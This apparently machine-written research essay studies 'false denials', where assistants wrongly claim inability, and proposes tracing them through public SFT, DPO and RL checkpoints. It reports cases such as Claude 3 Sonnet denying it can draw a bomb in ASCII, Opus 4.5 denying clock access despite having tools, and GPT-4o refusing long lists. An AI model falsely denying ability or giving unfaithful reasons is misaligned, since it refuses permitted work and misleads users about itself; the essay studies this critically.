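# Tracing false "I can't do that" answers to training stages with open base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints

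## What a false denial is, and why the training stage matters

Developers turn language models into assistants by training them in several stages, and the finished assistants sometimes tell users that they cannot do something they can do. Anthropic's February 2025 blog post *Won't vs. Can't* describes an example in which researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet, by then an older model, whether it could draw various things in ASCII art. The model said yes to a cat and drew one, but when asked about a bomb it answered "I do not actually have the capability to draw pictures" and went on to deny that it could make images of any kind.

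The two prompts differed only in the thing to draw. Both explicitly set morality aside and asked only whether the model was "physically" able. The model's answers split the same way between a mango and death, between two friends and one person bullying another, and between a cute puppy and a demonic, half-starved zombie puppy. Typing a picture of a bomb takes no more skills than typing one of a cat, so the subject seems to have changed what the model claimed about its own abilities.

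In about three quarters of the pairs the researchers tried, the model said it could draw the pleasant subject but not the unpleasant one. It never did the reverse, which is the most telling detail in the post, since plain confusion about ASCII art should have produced some reversals. But Anthropic picked the examples, the post doesn't give the total number of pairs, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not behave this way. The researchers make no strong claim about how often Claude models do this or why, and they suspect that the odd word "physically" helped tip the answers.

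### Three tests

A false denial is an answer in which a model wrongly claims that it can't do a task or isn't allowed to. The model is able to do the task, and neither the developer's rules nor the instructions for that conversation forbid it.

The bomb answer meets all three conditions fairly clearly. A bomb made of slashes and brackets harms nobody, and the model could plainly draw with characters. A strict tester would still want to see it draw the bomb under some other wording, because drawing a cat is only evidence that it can draw a bomb. Two further cases from the same post are less clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to search the code-hosting site GitHub for projects about "delicious fish", produced a list. For "rotten fish", it apologised that it could not search GitHub in real time. The apology was true, because the model had no internet access and could only have listed projects from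 memory, so on a literal reading of the three conditions it is not a false denial. The model took the word "search" more broadly in the first request than in the second.

The other case involved an early snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) that could operate a computer. One of the researchers had spent hours watching fresh copies of it edit spreadsheets and browse Wikipedia. When a new copy was asked for photos of that researcher on the web, it replied that it could not access the internet. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, and it clicked on the text editor next to the Firefox icon. The claim about internet access was false. It is more arguable whether the task was permitted, because a developer might well want a model to be careful about looking up private people.

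Ability also depends on the tools available, so the same denial can be true in one set-up and false in another. *Ignava Negatio* (Latin for "slothful denial"), an essay on the forum LessWrong, records six occasions in January 2026 on which Claude Opus 4.5 told one user that it had no access to a clock. A language model without tools has no clock, but this one could run commands on a Linux machine, including the command that prints the time, and its instructions said that it had such a machine. It ran the command correctly once the user pointed this out. The denials continued even though the user had saved a standing instruction to check for tools before claiming inability. These conversations show directly that the model had the ability it denied, but six conversations with one person can't establish how often such denials happen. The essay's explanation, that the model settles on a stock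 phrase before it takes its context into account, is a guess.

Other reports are weaker on that point. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, uses the term "functional refusal" for answers in which a model says a logically feasible task is unavailable. The evidence is a single 86-turn dialogue in which a model readily assessed outside companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider. Lee infers that the model was able to do so from its answers on similar tasks, but the dialogue does not settle whether it could have assessed its provider equally well or really lacked the documents it said it lacked.

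Four other kinds of answer look like false denials, and any count has to keep them apart.

| Answer | Example | Permitted? | Able? | Claims an inability or a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False denial | A model that has just drawn a cat says it has no means of making ASCII art | Yes | Yes | Yes, falsely |
| Safety refusal | A model declines to write a phishing email | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Over-refusal | A model declines to explain how to shoot a portrait at dusk | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, and then it is a false denial too |
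| Correct statement of a limit | A model with no tools says that it cannot send an email | Yes | No | Yes, truly |
| Failed attempt | A model draws a "cat" that nobody would recognise | Yes | Not on this try | No |

In practice, false denials are hard to tell from refusals because English speakers use "can't" for both inability and unwillingness. OpenAI's published rules for its models have at times called for this ambiguous wording. *SpecEval (2025)*, a study of how well models follow such rules, quotes a passage telling the model to refuse with "a brief statement of inability to comply", for instance "I can't help with that". A proper safety refusal under those rules therefore reads like a statement about capacity. Automatic counts also tend to miss this difference. *No for Some, Yes for Others (2025)*, a study of how personas in the prompt affect refusals, detects refusals by their opening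 words, and its list groups "i can't", "i'm not able" and "it's impossible" with "it is not ethical". That is reasonable for counting refusals, but the resulting rate can't be used to count false denials unless someone checks the answers themselves.

A model that ought not to help can refuse honestly. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, the model may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about the fact that it is not helping. Zvi quotes this passage with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. By the constitution's standard, "I won't draw this" would have been an acceptable reply to a forbidden request, but not "I have no ability to draw".

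### "Cannot" and "should not"

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, built a classification of refusals around this difference. They drew on earlier work and on refusals that they found in public training datasets, and arrived at 16 categories on two main branches. The "should not" branch covers requests that would break a law, invade someone's privacy or call for explicit content, among others. On the "cannot" branch, three categories matter most for false denials:

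- *Modalities*: the model lacks the channel that the task needs, as when a text-only model receives a request for a photograph.
- *Skills*: the model lacks the competence, as with a calculation too hard for it.
- *Missing information*: the model lacks a fact or a piece of context, such as news from after its training data ends or the program that the user wants it to fix.

The branches overlap. A request for a graphic image may fall under both explicit content and modalities, and von Recum and colleagues abandoned mutually exclusive categories for this reason. People also disagree about which category an answer belongs in. When four annotators each labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen a varied sample and many of the answers contained no clear reason.

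The classification records the kind of refusal but not whether it was warranted. A text-only model that declines to produce a photograph and Claude 3 Sonnet saying it can't make ASCII art would both be classified under modalities, but only Claude is wrong. Claude's answer about the bomb is also hard to classify because its stated reason belongs to the "cannot" branch, while the apparent trigger, an unpleasant subject, belongs to "should not". Anthropic treats this as an unfaithful explanation, meaning that the reason a model gives misrepresents what led to its answer.

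Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Of these refusals, 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no substantive reason, 6% appealed to policy and 1% claimed incapacity. Open claims of incapacity are therefore rare when a request is plainly harmful, but we can infer little from this about false denials, which by definition concern permitted tasks and so can't occur in response to harmful prompts.

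Models can also refuse harmless requests for reasons unrelated to safety. *RefusalBench (2025)* tests whether models answer questions from supplied documents when the documents allow it and decline when they do not. On its single-document test, GPT-4o answered in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but it wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. These refusals come close to false denials, but a question counts as answerable if the documents support an answer, and GPT-4o might still have got some of those questions wrong had it tried.

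Models should still admit their real limits. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, from Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the open OLMo and Tülu models, argues that acknowledging an incapability is the right response to some requests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident about which tasks it would complete. Developers therefore have good reason to teach models to say "I can't", and false denials may arise when models extend that lesson to tasks they can do.

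### What each training stage does

A model's weights are the large set of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training, and anyone who has the file can run it as a separate model.

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which traced how a small OLMo 2 model came to deny being conscious, reports that this model was pretrained on four trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may well write another question, because on the web one question often follows another. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports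 that base models can nonetheless produce refusals, even before any assistant training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. SFT uses far less text than pretraining; Šekrst estimates that the OLMo 2 examples total about 0.65 billion tokens, roughly a six-thousandth of the pretraining text. People also chose these examples deliberately, unlike most web text. An example in which the assistant writes "I can't open links" teaches the model to write the same after similar requests, whether or not the model being trained can open links.

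Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The procedure itself does not check whether a claim of inability in either answer is correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method with a similar purpose, first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the assistant for answers that score well.

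In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums with known results. Training then makes the answers that passed the check more likely. This method doesn't use example answers for the model to copy or comparisons of two answers for style.

### Where the denial could enter

When a finished assistant falsely denies that it can do some task, the base model may already have tended to do so, or a later training stage may have added the habit. A later stage may also have strengthened an existing habit, or weakened it without removing it. Questioning the finished model cannot reveal which of these happened. Šekrst compares the problem to tasting ice cream, which reveals that it is sweet but not when the sugar was added.

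A false denial can have plausible explanations that point to different training stages. In *The refusal problem in large language models*, Goedecke describes asking GPT-4o for the French name of every integer up to a thousand, with the number of letters in each. The model would answer that this was too much output, yet it readily produced the list in blocks of twenty. Goedecke offers several possible causes, including that the training text contains few long, mechanical lists, or that the people who rated answers during assistant training marked such lists down. If the cause is the pretraining text, the base model should already tend to break off long lists. If the cause is the ratings, the habit should appear, or at least grow sharply, during preference training. Goedecke presents these as opinions, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them on GPT-4o without the checkpoints from between its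 training stages.

The check is possible with open models because their developers release the checkpoints and much of the data. Researchers already use this openness to study other behaviours. Ai2 describes a study, led by Kaijie Mo at the University of Texas at Austin, of how a model judges drugs by the form of their names instead of by knowledge about them. The team chose Olmo 3 because they could trace this behaviour back to the model's training data. No published study appears to have traced false denials of feasible, permitted tasks through every training stage of a released model.

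Knowing which stage introduced a false denial helps anyone trying to repair the model, because each stage has its own data to change. Šekrst counted the phrase "I don't have access" about 100 times per billion tokens in a web corpus close to OLMo 2's pretraining text, about 730 times in the SFT examples and about 1,490 times in the preference data. Many of those sentences may be true, so the counts help identify data worth searching but don't establish that any of the sentences are false.

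If the SFT examples are the source, a developer can rewrite or drop the faulty ones and train again from the base model. There is some evidence that such edits work on a related problem, the over-refusal of harmless questions containing words like "shoot". *Refuse without Refusal* split the refusals in safety-training data into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and an explanation of why the request was harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced over-refusal, while safety stayed comparable. If the preference pairs are the source, the developer has to check which answers were marked as preferred. Cleaning the SFT examples may achieve little in that case, since the next stage would bring the false denials back. A fault in RLVR would call for different problems or a different checking program. If the false denials came from pretraining, fixing them there would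 be very expensive because it would mean training on trillions of tokens again, so a developer would more likely try to train them away in a later stage.

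## Which checkpoints are public, and what changes between one and the next

Comparing training stages requires a copy of the model from the end of each stage, and few developers publish them all. Many release only a base model and a finished assistant, and withhold the data for post-training (all the training that follows the base model). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, had public post-training data. The main exceptions come from Ai2.

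| Pipeline | Sizes (billions of weights) | Base model | Model after SFT | Model after DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama 3.1, from Meta | Public | Public | After RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | OLMo 2 | Public | Public | After RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7, 32 | Olmo 3 | Public | Public | After RLVR; two versions at 32B (3 and 3.1) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7, 32 (the 32B is numbered 3.1) | Olmo 3 | Public | Public | After RLVR |
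| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | Olmo 3 | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | After reinforcement learning straight from the base |

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly.

Other open projects could supply more cases. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) credit Apertus and Marin with publishing data from the whole course of training, and they mention SmolLM3 as one of the few recent reasoning models to have gone through preference tuning. An outsider can use open data to retrain a missing stage, but the result is a new model, not the one the developer built on, so anyone adding these projects to the comparison would also need their original intermediate models.

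### Tülu 3 8B

Tülu 3 8B has the simplest history of the models in the table. Ai2 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, starting each stage from the model the previous one produced.

| Step | What training rewards | Prompts | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to SFT | Reproducing example answers | Public datasets, plus synthetic prompts for maths, Python and precise instructions | Public datasets and language models |
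| SFT to DPO | Making the preferred answer of a pair more likely | Prompts from the SFT stage, real user conversations and more precise instructions | The SFT model and other language models |
| DPO to final model | Giving answers that pass an automatic check | School maths, harder maths and instructions with checkable constraints | The model in training |

Every step changes several things at once, and the first changes the most because it also introduces the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. A jump in denials between Llama 3.1 8B and the SFT model could therefore come from the example answers or from the new format. The SFT data is public, so a researcher can search it for false claims of inability. Nobody outside Meta can search Llama's pretraining text, so researchers using this pipeline can't trace a denial any further back if it already appears in the base model.

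For the second step, Lambert and colleagues built the preference data by comparing the SFT model's own answers with those of other models. If the SFT model often made false denials, some of them would probably have been included in that comparison, where they could have been marked as either the preferred or the rejected answer.

RLVR used a much narrower set of tasks, made up of sums, maths problems and instructions such as to use a required format. None involves drawing in ASCII or using a clock. If denials that the model can do such tasks became more or less common between the DPO model and the final one, the change would be a side effect of training on something else.

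The 70B and 405B versions went through the same stages, so they can show whether a pattern found at 8B holds in larger models. They are not exact repeats, because Ai2 made a separate preference dataset for each size.

### Two assistants from one Llama base

Meta also makes its own assistant from Llama 3.1 8B, called Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Comparing it with the base model gives the total effect of Meta's post-training, which is the sum of the changes at each stage. If *d* is the share of feasible tasks that a model falsely says it can't do, then for a pipeline like Tülu's:

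*d*(final) − *d*(base) = [*d*(SFT) − *d*(base)] + [*d*(DPO) − *d*(SFT)] + [*d*(final) − *d*(DPO)]

With only the base and final checkpoints, nobody can work out how much SFT, DPO and RL each changed the rate of false denials. Suppose a base model denies 5% of feasible tasks and the finished assistant denies 8%. SFT might have added three points and the later stages nothing, or SFT might have added 20 points and DPO removed 17. In the second case, the SFT data contains a serious fault that DPO mostly hides. Lambert and colleagues cite the Llama 3 work among those that moved to several rounds of training with more than one objective, which makes Meta's pipeline even harder to separate into stages.

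Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Tülu 3 8B is more informative because both started from the same weights, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. If one gave far more false "I can't do that" answers than the other on the same test, the cause would have to be post-training or how the two respond to the test's format. If they gave about the same number, the cause could be the shared base, but the two developers could also have taught the same habit separately, especially if both used training answers written by similar models. Testing the base and the Tülu SFT model would help distinguish these explanations.

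The two assistants are also close in ability, which matters because a task has to be feasible for both. Lambert and colleagues report averages of 65.1 for Tülu 3 8B and 62.9 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across their tests. Tülu scores 87.6 to Llama's 83.4 on the school maths test GSM8K, and 83.9 to Llama's 86.3 on the coding test HumanEval. Tülu leads by about ten points in both a chat comparison and a six-test safety average, which are two of the widest gaps. So two pipelines that start from the same base can produce models that behave rather differently on safety tests, though the safety average doesn't measure false denials.

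### The extra stage behind Olmo 3 Instruct

Ettinger and colleagues state that they started Olmo 3's Instruct SFT from the Think SFT model to give it a "warm-start". The step from the base to the Instruct SFT model therefore includes two rounds of training, the first much larger than the second. At 7B, Think SFT used 45.4 billion tokens and Instruct SFT used 3.4 billion. Readers of the release list will probably assume that the Instruct SFT model was trained directly from the base, because the table in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* places it directly under the base in the Instruct columns.

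The 7B Instruct model thus has five checkpoints in its line of descent and four steps between them.

| Step | What training rewards | Prompts | Source of the answers | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Think SFT | Reproducing answers with written-out reasoning | 2.27 million, about 72% of them maths, science or code | Mainly the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Think SFT to Instruct SFT | Reproducing direct answers | 2.15 million, including 302,406 from real user conversations and 227,579 on tool use | Earlier datasets with the reasoning cut out, GPT-4.1 and other models | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
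| Instruct SFT to Instruct DPO | Making the preferred answer of a pair more likely | 259,922, mostly from the Instruct SFT pool | Pairs contrasting better and worse answers from other models | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instruct DPO to final model | Scoring well with checking programs or a judge model | 171,950 on maths, code, precise instructions and general chat | The model in training | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Think and Instruct lines split after Think SFT, so the Instruct models are not built on the Think DPO model or the final Think model. A comparison that placed Think DPO before Instruct SFT would get the training sequence wrong.

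Ai2 adopted the warm start because it raised benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate 7B Instruct model both with and without Think SFT first, and Think SFT raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. They also found that the Instruct SFT models gave short answers with no trace of the written-out reasoning, but a habit of claiming inability could survive that change of style. This pair of models would suit a study of denials, since one went through Think SFT and the other didn't. But Ettinger and colleagues report only benchmark scores for the pair, and the version without Think SFT isn't among the released models that Ai2 lists. A researcher can still measure denials in the Think SFT model as well, and so split the long step in two.

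A denial about tools is most likely to change at Instruct SFT. That stage contains all of the Instruct line's dedicated tool-use conversations, and the prompt lists for DPO and reinforcement learning contain none. At the same stage, Ai2 put tool descriptions in the system prompt and added special tokens to mark tool calls, which the Think models had marked with ordinary text. The model's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right tool and fills in its settings correctly, was 48.9 after SFT, 49.6 after DPO and 49.8 at the end. Because tool skill hardly changed after SFT, a large later change in tool denials would have to come from something other than skill.

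The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, fell by a factor of 80 between Instruct SFT and Instruct DPO. The rates alone don't show how much effect each stage had, because the stages also differ in objective and number of updates. But a low rate is a reason for care when a later stage seems to do nothing. Think DPO at 7B, for instance, used a rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth of the rate for Instruct DPO. If denials stayed level across that stage, the preference pairs might have been harmless, or the training might have changed the weights too little to show their effect.

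Two details complicate the last step. Although Ai2 labels the final models "RLVR", about 29% of the reinforcement learning prompts for Instruct are general chat, where a language model scores the answers, sometimes against a reference answer. Such a judge can directly reward or penalise a claim of inability, which a maths checker cannot do. Ettinger and colleagues also ran this stage from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that did slightly worse on benchmarks but better in informal trials, and then chose among the results. A researcher should therefore confirm that the final model started from the published DPO model before subtracting one denial rate from the other.

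The training data also differs between the 7B and 32B models. Before training the 32B Think model, Ai2 removed examples in which the answer gave another model's identity, along with irrelevant prompts such as requests to generate a photo. The 32B set has about 14,500 fewer examples. A text-only model could easily learn to say "I can't create images" from requests for photos, so if the two sizes differ in denials of that kind, the cause might be the data rather than the number of weights.

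### Assistant text in the base model

The Olmo 3 base had seen assistant-style conversations before any SFT. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ai2 ran a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills and prepare the model for post-training. The mix included:

- 1.1 billion tokens from the Tülu 3 SFT data
- 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions
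- about 8.3 billion tokens of written-out reasoning from other models.

The Tülu portion included examples that Ai2 had filtered out of the final Tülu 3 data. A third stage, which trained the model to handle long documents, took about two thirds of its text from the midtraining mix, so the model saw some of this material again.

If the Tülu examples contain false claims of inability, the Olmo 3 base may have learned to make such claims during midtraining. The difference between the base and the SFT model would then understate the total effect of assistant data, because the base model's results would already include part of it. Ai2 also released intermediate checkpoints from base training, so a researcher could check this by comparing the model before and after midtraining. However, most of the midtraining mix was web text, maths, code and question answering, and any of these might also affect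 the result.

Ettinger and colleagues trained on two versions of the mix, one with the instruction and reasoning data and one without, keeping the number of tokens the same. The average score on their base-model tests was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without. This comparison is cleaner than one between two successive stages, but the tests again measured ability, not denials.

Olmo 3's developers removed the chat format from these conversations and joined the messages with blank lines. In smaller trials that kept the special tokens marking each speaker, the model produced those tokens in its own output. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The Olmo 3 base was therefore trained on many conversations but not on the special tokens used to format them for the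 later models, and its replies may depend heavily on how a tester lays out the prompt.

Midtraining also affects how to interpret the RL-Zero models. Ai2 trained these from the 7B base by reinforcement learning, with separate versions for maths, code, precise instructions and general chat, and one for a mixture of all four. None of them went through SFT or DPO, so their denials could only have come from the base or from reinforcement learning. They may still have been trained on examples of an assistant declining a task, because the Tülu data used to train the base might include some.

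### Checkpoints from within a stage

A stage can last for thousands of updates, so comparing the checkpoints before and after it doesn't show when the behaviour changed. Ai2 has also released checkpoints from within post-training stages, labelled by the number of updates completed. The loading instructions for the 32B Instruct SFT model use step 1,375 as their example. A denial rate that rose sharply over the first few hundred updates would suggest that the model had quickly adopted a general manner of answering. A slow rise would fit better with learning from scattered examples, and a sudden rise halfway through would be a reason to check the data the model had just been trained on.

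cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers the very start of one stage. This outside group repeated the first 100 updates of Think SFT at 32B, using Ai2's own prepared data in its original order, and saved the model at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They made the checkpoints to study when a model begins to say that it is being tested, but anyone could put questions about ability to the same five models. At Ai2's batch size of 4 million tokens, 100 updates cover about 400 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the 45.2 billion in the full stage. A denial habit that developed later would not appear in them.

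The replication also doesn't lead directly to the official Think SFT model. Ai2 made the 32B version by averaging the weights of two runs with different learning rates, so it isn't a checkpoint from either run. The early checkpoints can show how this kind of training begins, but the merge could also raise or lower denials between step 100 and the released model.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 reinforcement learning updates, then continued the same run to 2,300 updates and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Few other pairs of released models come as close to differing only in the amount of training, so a change in how often these two deny being able to do something would be easier to interpret than most.

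## How to measure false denials the same way at every checkpoint

To compare checkpoints, a tester needs one fixed set of tasks that every checkpoint receives in the same wording. The tester chooses the tasks, shows that each is permitted and within the model's ability, collects answers, labels them and then compares one checkpoint with the next. For a checkpoint *k*, the rate of false denials is

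*d*(*k*) = (feasible items that *k* denies) / (all items feasible for *k*)

where a feasible item is a permitted task that *k* has shown it can do. A model that can do 400 of the tasks but says it can't do 20 of them has a rate of 5%. If it tries one of the 400 and happens to fail, the item stays in the denominator, but the failure is not a denial.

### Choosing the tasks

Several public tests measure how often models refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 biology benchmark by Weidener and colleagues (unrelated to the document test of the same name described earlier), summarises two of them, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but look unsafe. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, stronger safety alignment went with more over-refusal. A third test, CoCoNot, came out of Ai2's work on noncompliance. Its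 contrast set contains requests that a model should answer but that resemble ones it should decline.

All three benchmarks count a refusal whether the model says "I won't" or "I can't", but only "I can't" can be a false denial, so none of them measures false denials alone. XSTest and OR-Bench also use prompts chosen to resemble dangerous requests, so they would mostly miss a model that denies having a clock or says a list is too long to write. CoCoNot's contrast set comes closer, because some of the requests it imitates are beyond a model's abilities, but Ai2 has also used CoCoNot data in training, so a good score may partly reflect that training. Prompts from all three are usable if the tester relabels the answers and shows that each checkpoint can do the task.

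The "cannot" branch of von Recum and colleagues' classification is a better guide to what else the test should contain, since it lists the limits that models tend to claim. The overall refusal rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* gave 16 models three harmless classification tasks, and the average refusal rate was 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. Overall rates are therefore comparable between checkpoints only if the items are identical, and separate rates for each kind of task are more informative.

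### Infeasible twins

A model that never says "I can't" scores zero on the formula above, even if it invents a summary of a file that nobody attached. To catch this, the tester pairs each feasible item with an infeasible version, changed only enough to remove something the task needs.

| Feasible item | Infeasible twin | How to check an answer to the feasible item |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the text pasted below | Summarise the attached file, with no file attached | Compare with a list of the text's main points |
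| Draw a cat with keyboard characters | Take a photograph of a cat | Ask people who haven't seen the prompt what it shows |
| Give the current time, with a clock tool available | The same request with the clock tool removed | Compare with the tool's output |
| Answer a question about a news report supplied in the prompt | The same question about the same recent event, with no report | Compare with the report |

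The tester then reports the denial rate separately for the feasible items and the twins. Suppose an SFT model denies 10% of the feasible items and 90% of the twins, while the DPO model trained from it denies 4% and 50%. The false denial rate has more than halved, but the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 80 points to 46. The DPO model is therefore worse at telling possible tasks from impossible ones, and much of its apparent improvement may come from a general reluctance to say "I can't".

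Engineering problems show why it helps to score both versions. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version of each problem was solvable, and the other changed a single value or assumption so that the situation could not exist, such as a beam carrying more than the load at which it collapses. Two independent solution methods confirmed every answer and every impossibility. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

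On the impossible versions alone, the open model gpt-oss-120b did better than Claude Opus 4.8, rejecting 10 of 30 compared with 7. But gpt-oss-120b also rejected 14 of the 30 solvable versions, and the only reason it gave each time was the difficulty of calculating by hand, so it wasn't spotting flaws. Those 14 rejections may not all have been false denials. The model solved only 11 of the 52 easier problems in the same study, so its claim that the calculation was too hard may often have been true.

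In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically made twins of tasks that depend on tools. They had several strong models complete each task, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 originals. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 283 and agreed that over 94% were infeasible. The rest may be feasible, and a model that completed one would wrongly appear to have missed a limit. Some models also answered correctly without the tools, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to the public datasets. Twins that ask for the current time or a randomly generated number are safer, because no model can have memorised the answer.

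The largest study of the feasible/infeasible distinction itself is by Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, later retitled *Recognizing Limits*. They defined four kinds of task that a text-only model without tools can't do:

- acting in the physical world, such as changing a tyre
- acting in a digital environment, such as booking a flight
- handling images, sound or other non-text material
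- reporting on experiences that would require self-awareness.

Starting from a few handwritten examples, they had GPT-4 generate many more, along with a control group of feasible tasks. After removing near-duplicates and matching the two groups by length, they had 1,850 feasible and 1,898 infeasible tasks. No feasible task corresponds to a particular infeasible one.

Zhang and colleagues asked four models to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that each task was feasible. For a randomly chosen pair of one feasible and one infeasible task, GPT-4 had about a 96.5% chance of rating the feasible one higher, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 did worst on the same question, at about 86%. But when models received infeasible requests from another dataset, with no question about feasibility, GPT-4o declined only 58.5% of them and Llama 2 7B Chat only 21%. The two results come from different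 tasks and partly from different models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They still suggest that a model can rate a task as infeasible when asked about feasibility, yet fail to decline it when asked to do it.

The same paper shows why both rates are needed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions, then repeated the training with randomly chosen answers replaced by refusals. The refusal rate rose only from 13% to 14% on infeasible requests, but from 7% to 18.4% on supposedly feasible ones. A tester who looked only at the first rate would have concluded that the change did almost nothing.

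It's also risky to assume that all the requests treated as feasible really were. They came from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 7.5% of their Alpaca training data was infeasible. If the test portion contains a similar share, many of the refusals in the original 7% could have been correct. Zhang and colleagues didn't test feasibility by having the models do the tasks, so we can't tell from their figures how many were.

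### Showing that a task is permitted and feasible

Two or more reviewers should check each task against the developer's published rules and any system prompt used in the test to confirm that it is permitted. A good set includes some grim but harmless subjects and excludes any item on which the reviewers disagree. Including only bland tasks, such as summarising a recipe, would make agreement easier but leave out cases like Claude 3 Sonnet's answer about the bomb.

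To establish that a task is feasible for a model, the tester needs to have the model attempt it. *KnowRL* (2025), a study of models' knowledge of their own abilities, verifies a feasible task by prompting the model to attempt it and provide a solution. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), another such study, prompts the model to decide whether a task is feasible and, if so, to return the word "FEASIBLE". The second approach suits a study of what models believe about themselves, but it would ruin a count of false denials. A model that wrongly thinks it can't do a task would mark it as infeasible, and the tester would then discard the very items the test is meant to find. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found would cause the opposite error, adding tasks that the model can't do.

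The attempt that checks whether the model can do a task also has to use a different prompt from the test. If the tester judged ability from the test answer, every denial would count as inability and be dropped, so the false denial rate would always be zero. To check ability, the tester can reword the request, show a few worked examples first, or write the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. The test itself uses only the plain request.

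One success is weak evidence of ability when a lucky guess could produce it, as with a yes-or-no question. A sensible rule might require success on four of five tries, with a program checking the answers wherever possible. The rule will still miss some abilities that the tester's prompts didn't bring out, so the number of items counted as feasible is a minimum.

The set also changes from one checkpoint to the next, because training changes what the model can do. Consider another invented example:

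| | Able to do | Denied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, all its feasible items | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Final model, all its feasible items | 400 | 44 | 11% |
| Final model, the 300 items both can do | 300 | 18 | 6% |

The rate rises from 10% to 11% across all the items each model can do, but falls from 10% to 6% on the 300 tasks that both can do. The final model has learned 100 new tasks and denies being able to do 26 of them, perhaps because it still makes claims that were true of the SFT model. The rate on all feasible items describes what a user of the final model would encounter. Only the rate on shared items shows how the model's treatment of the same tasks has changed, so the tester should report it as well, using the items that every checkpoint in the pipeline can do.

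Yang and Wang compared older and newer versions of the same models in this way. In two comparisons, the newer version rejected more impossible problems, and both gaps remained on the problem pairs whose solvable version both models had solved. Only one gap reappeared when they reran the test. Shared items are mostly the easier ones, though, and a base model that can do little when prompted may leave very few. In that case, the tester can also report the rate on the items shared by each neighbouring pair of checkpoints, as long as nobody adds up the differences, since they come from different sets of tasks.

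### Collecting the answers

Small changes in the prompt can shift refusal rates more than a training stage is likely to. The biology *RefusalBench* tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of its questions. Depending on the system prompt, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models not made by Anthropic, and by at most 7 points for the Anthropic models. A tester should therefore keep the system prompt, the user's wording, any persona and the maximum answer length the same at every checkpoint. It is less clear whether base models and assistants can really receive the same prompt.

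The question asked must also stay the same. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found that models could reject a design as impossible when asked only whether it was feasible, but accept the same design when asked for a full answer. When asked only about feasibility, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design, including ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer. For false denials, this probably means that "Can you summarise this?" and "Summarise this" are separate tests. The second should be the main one, because a false denial there leaves the user without the summary.

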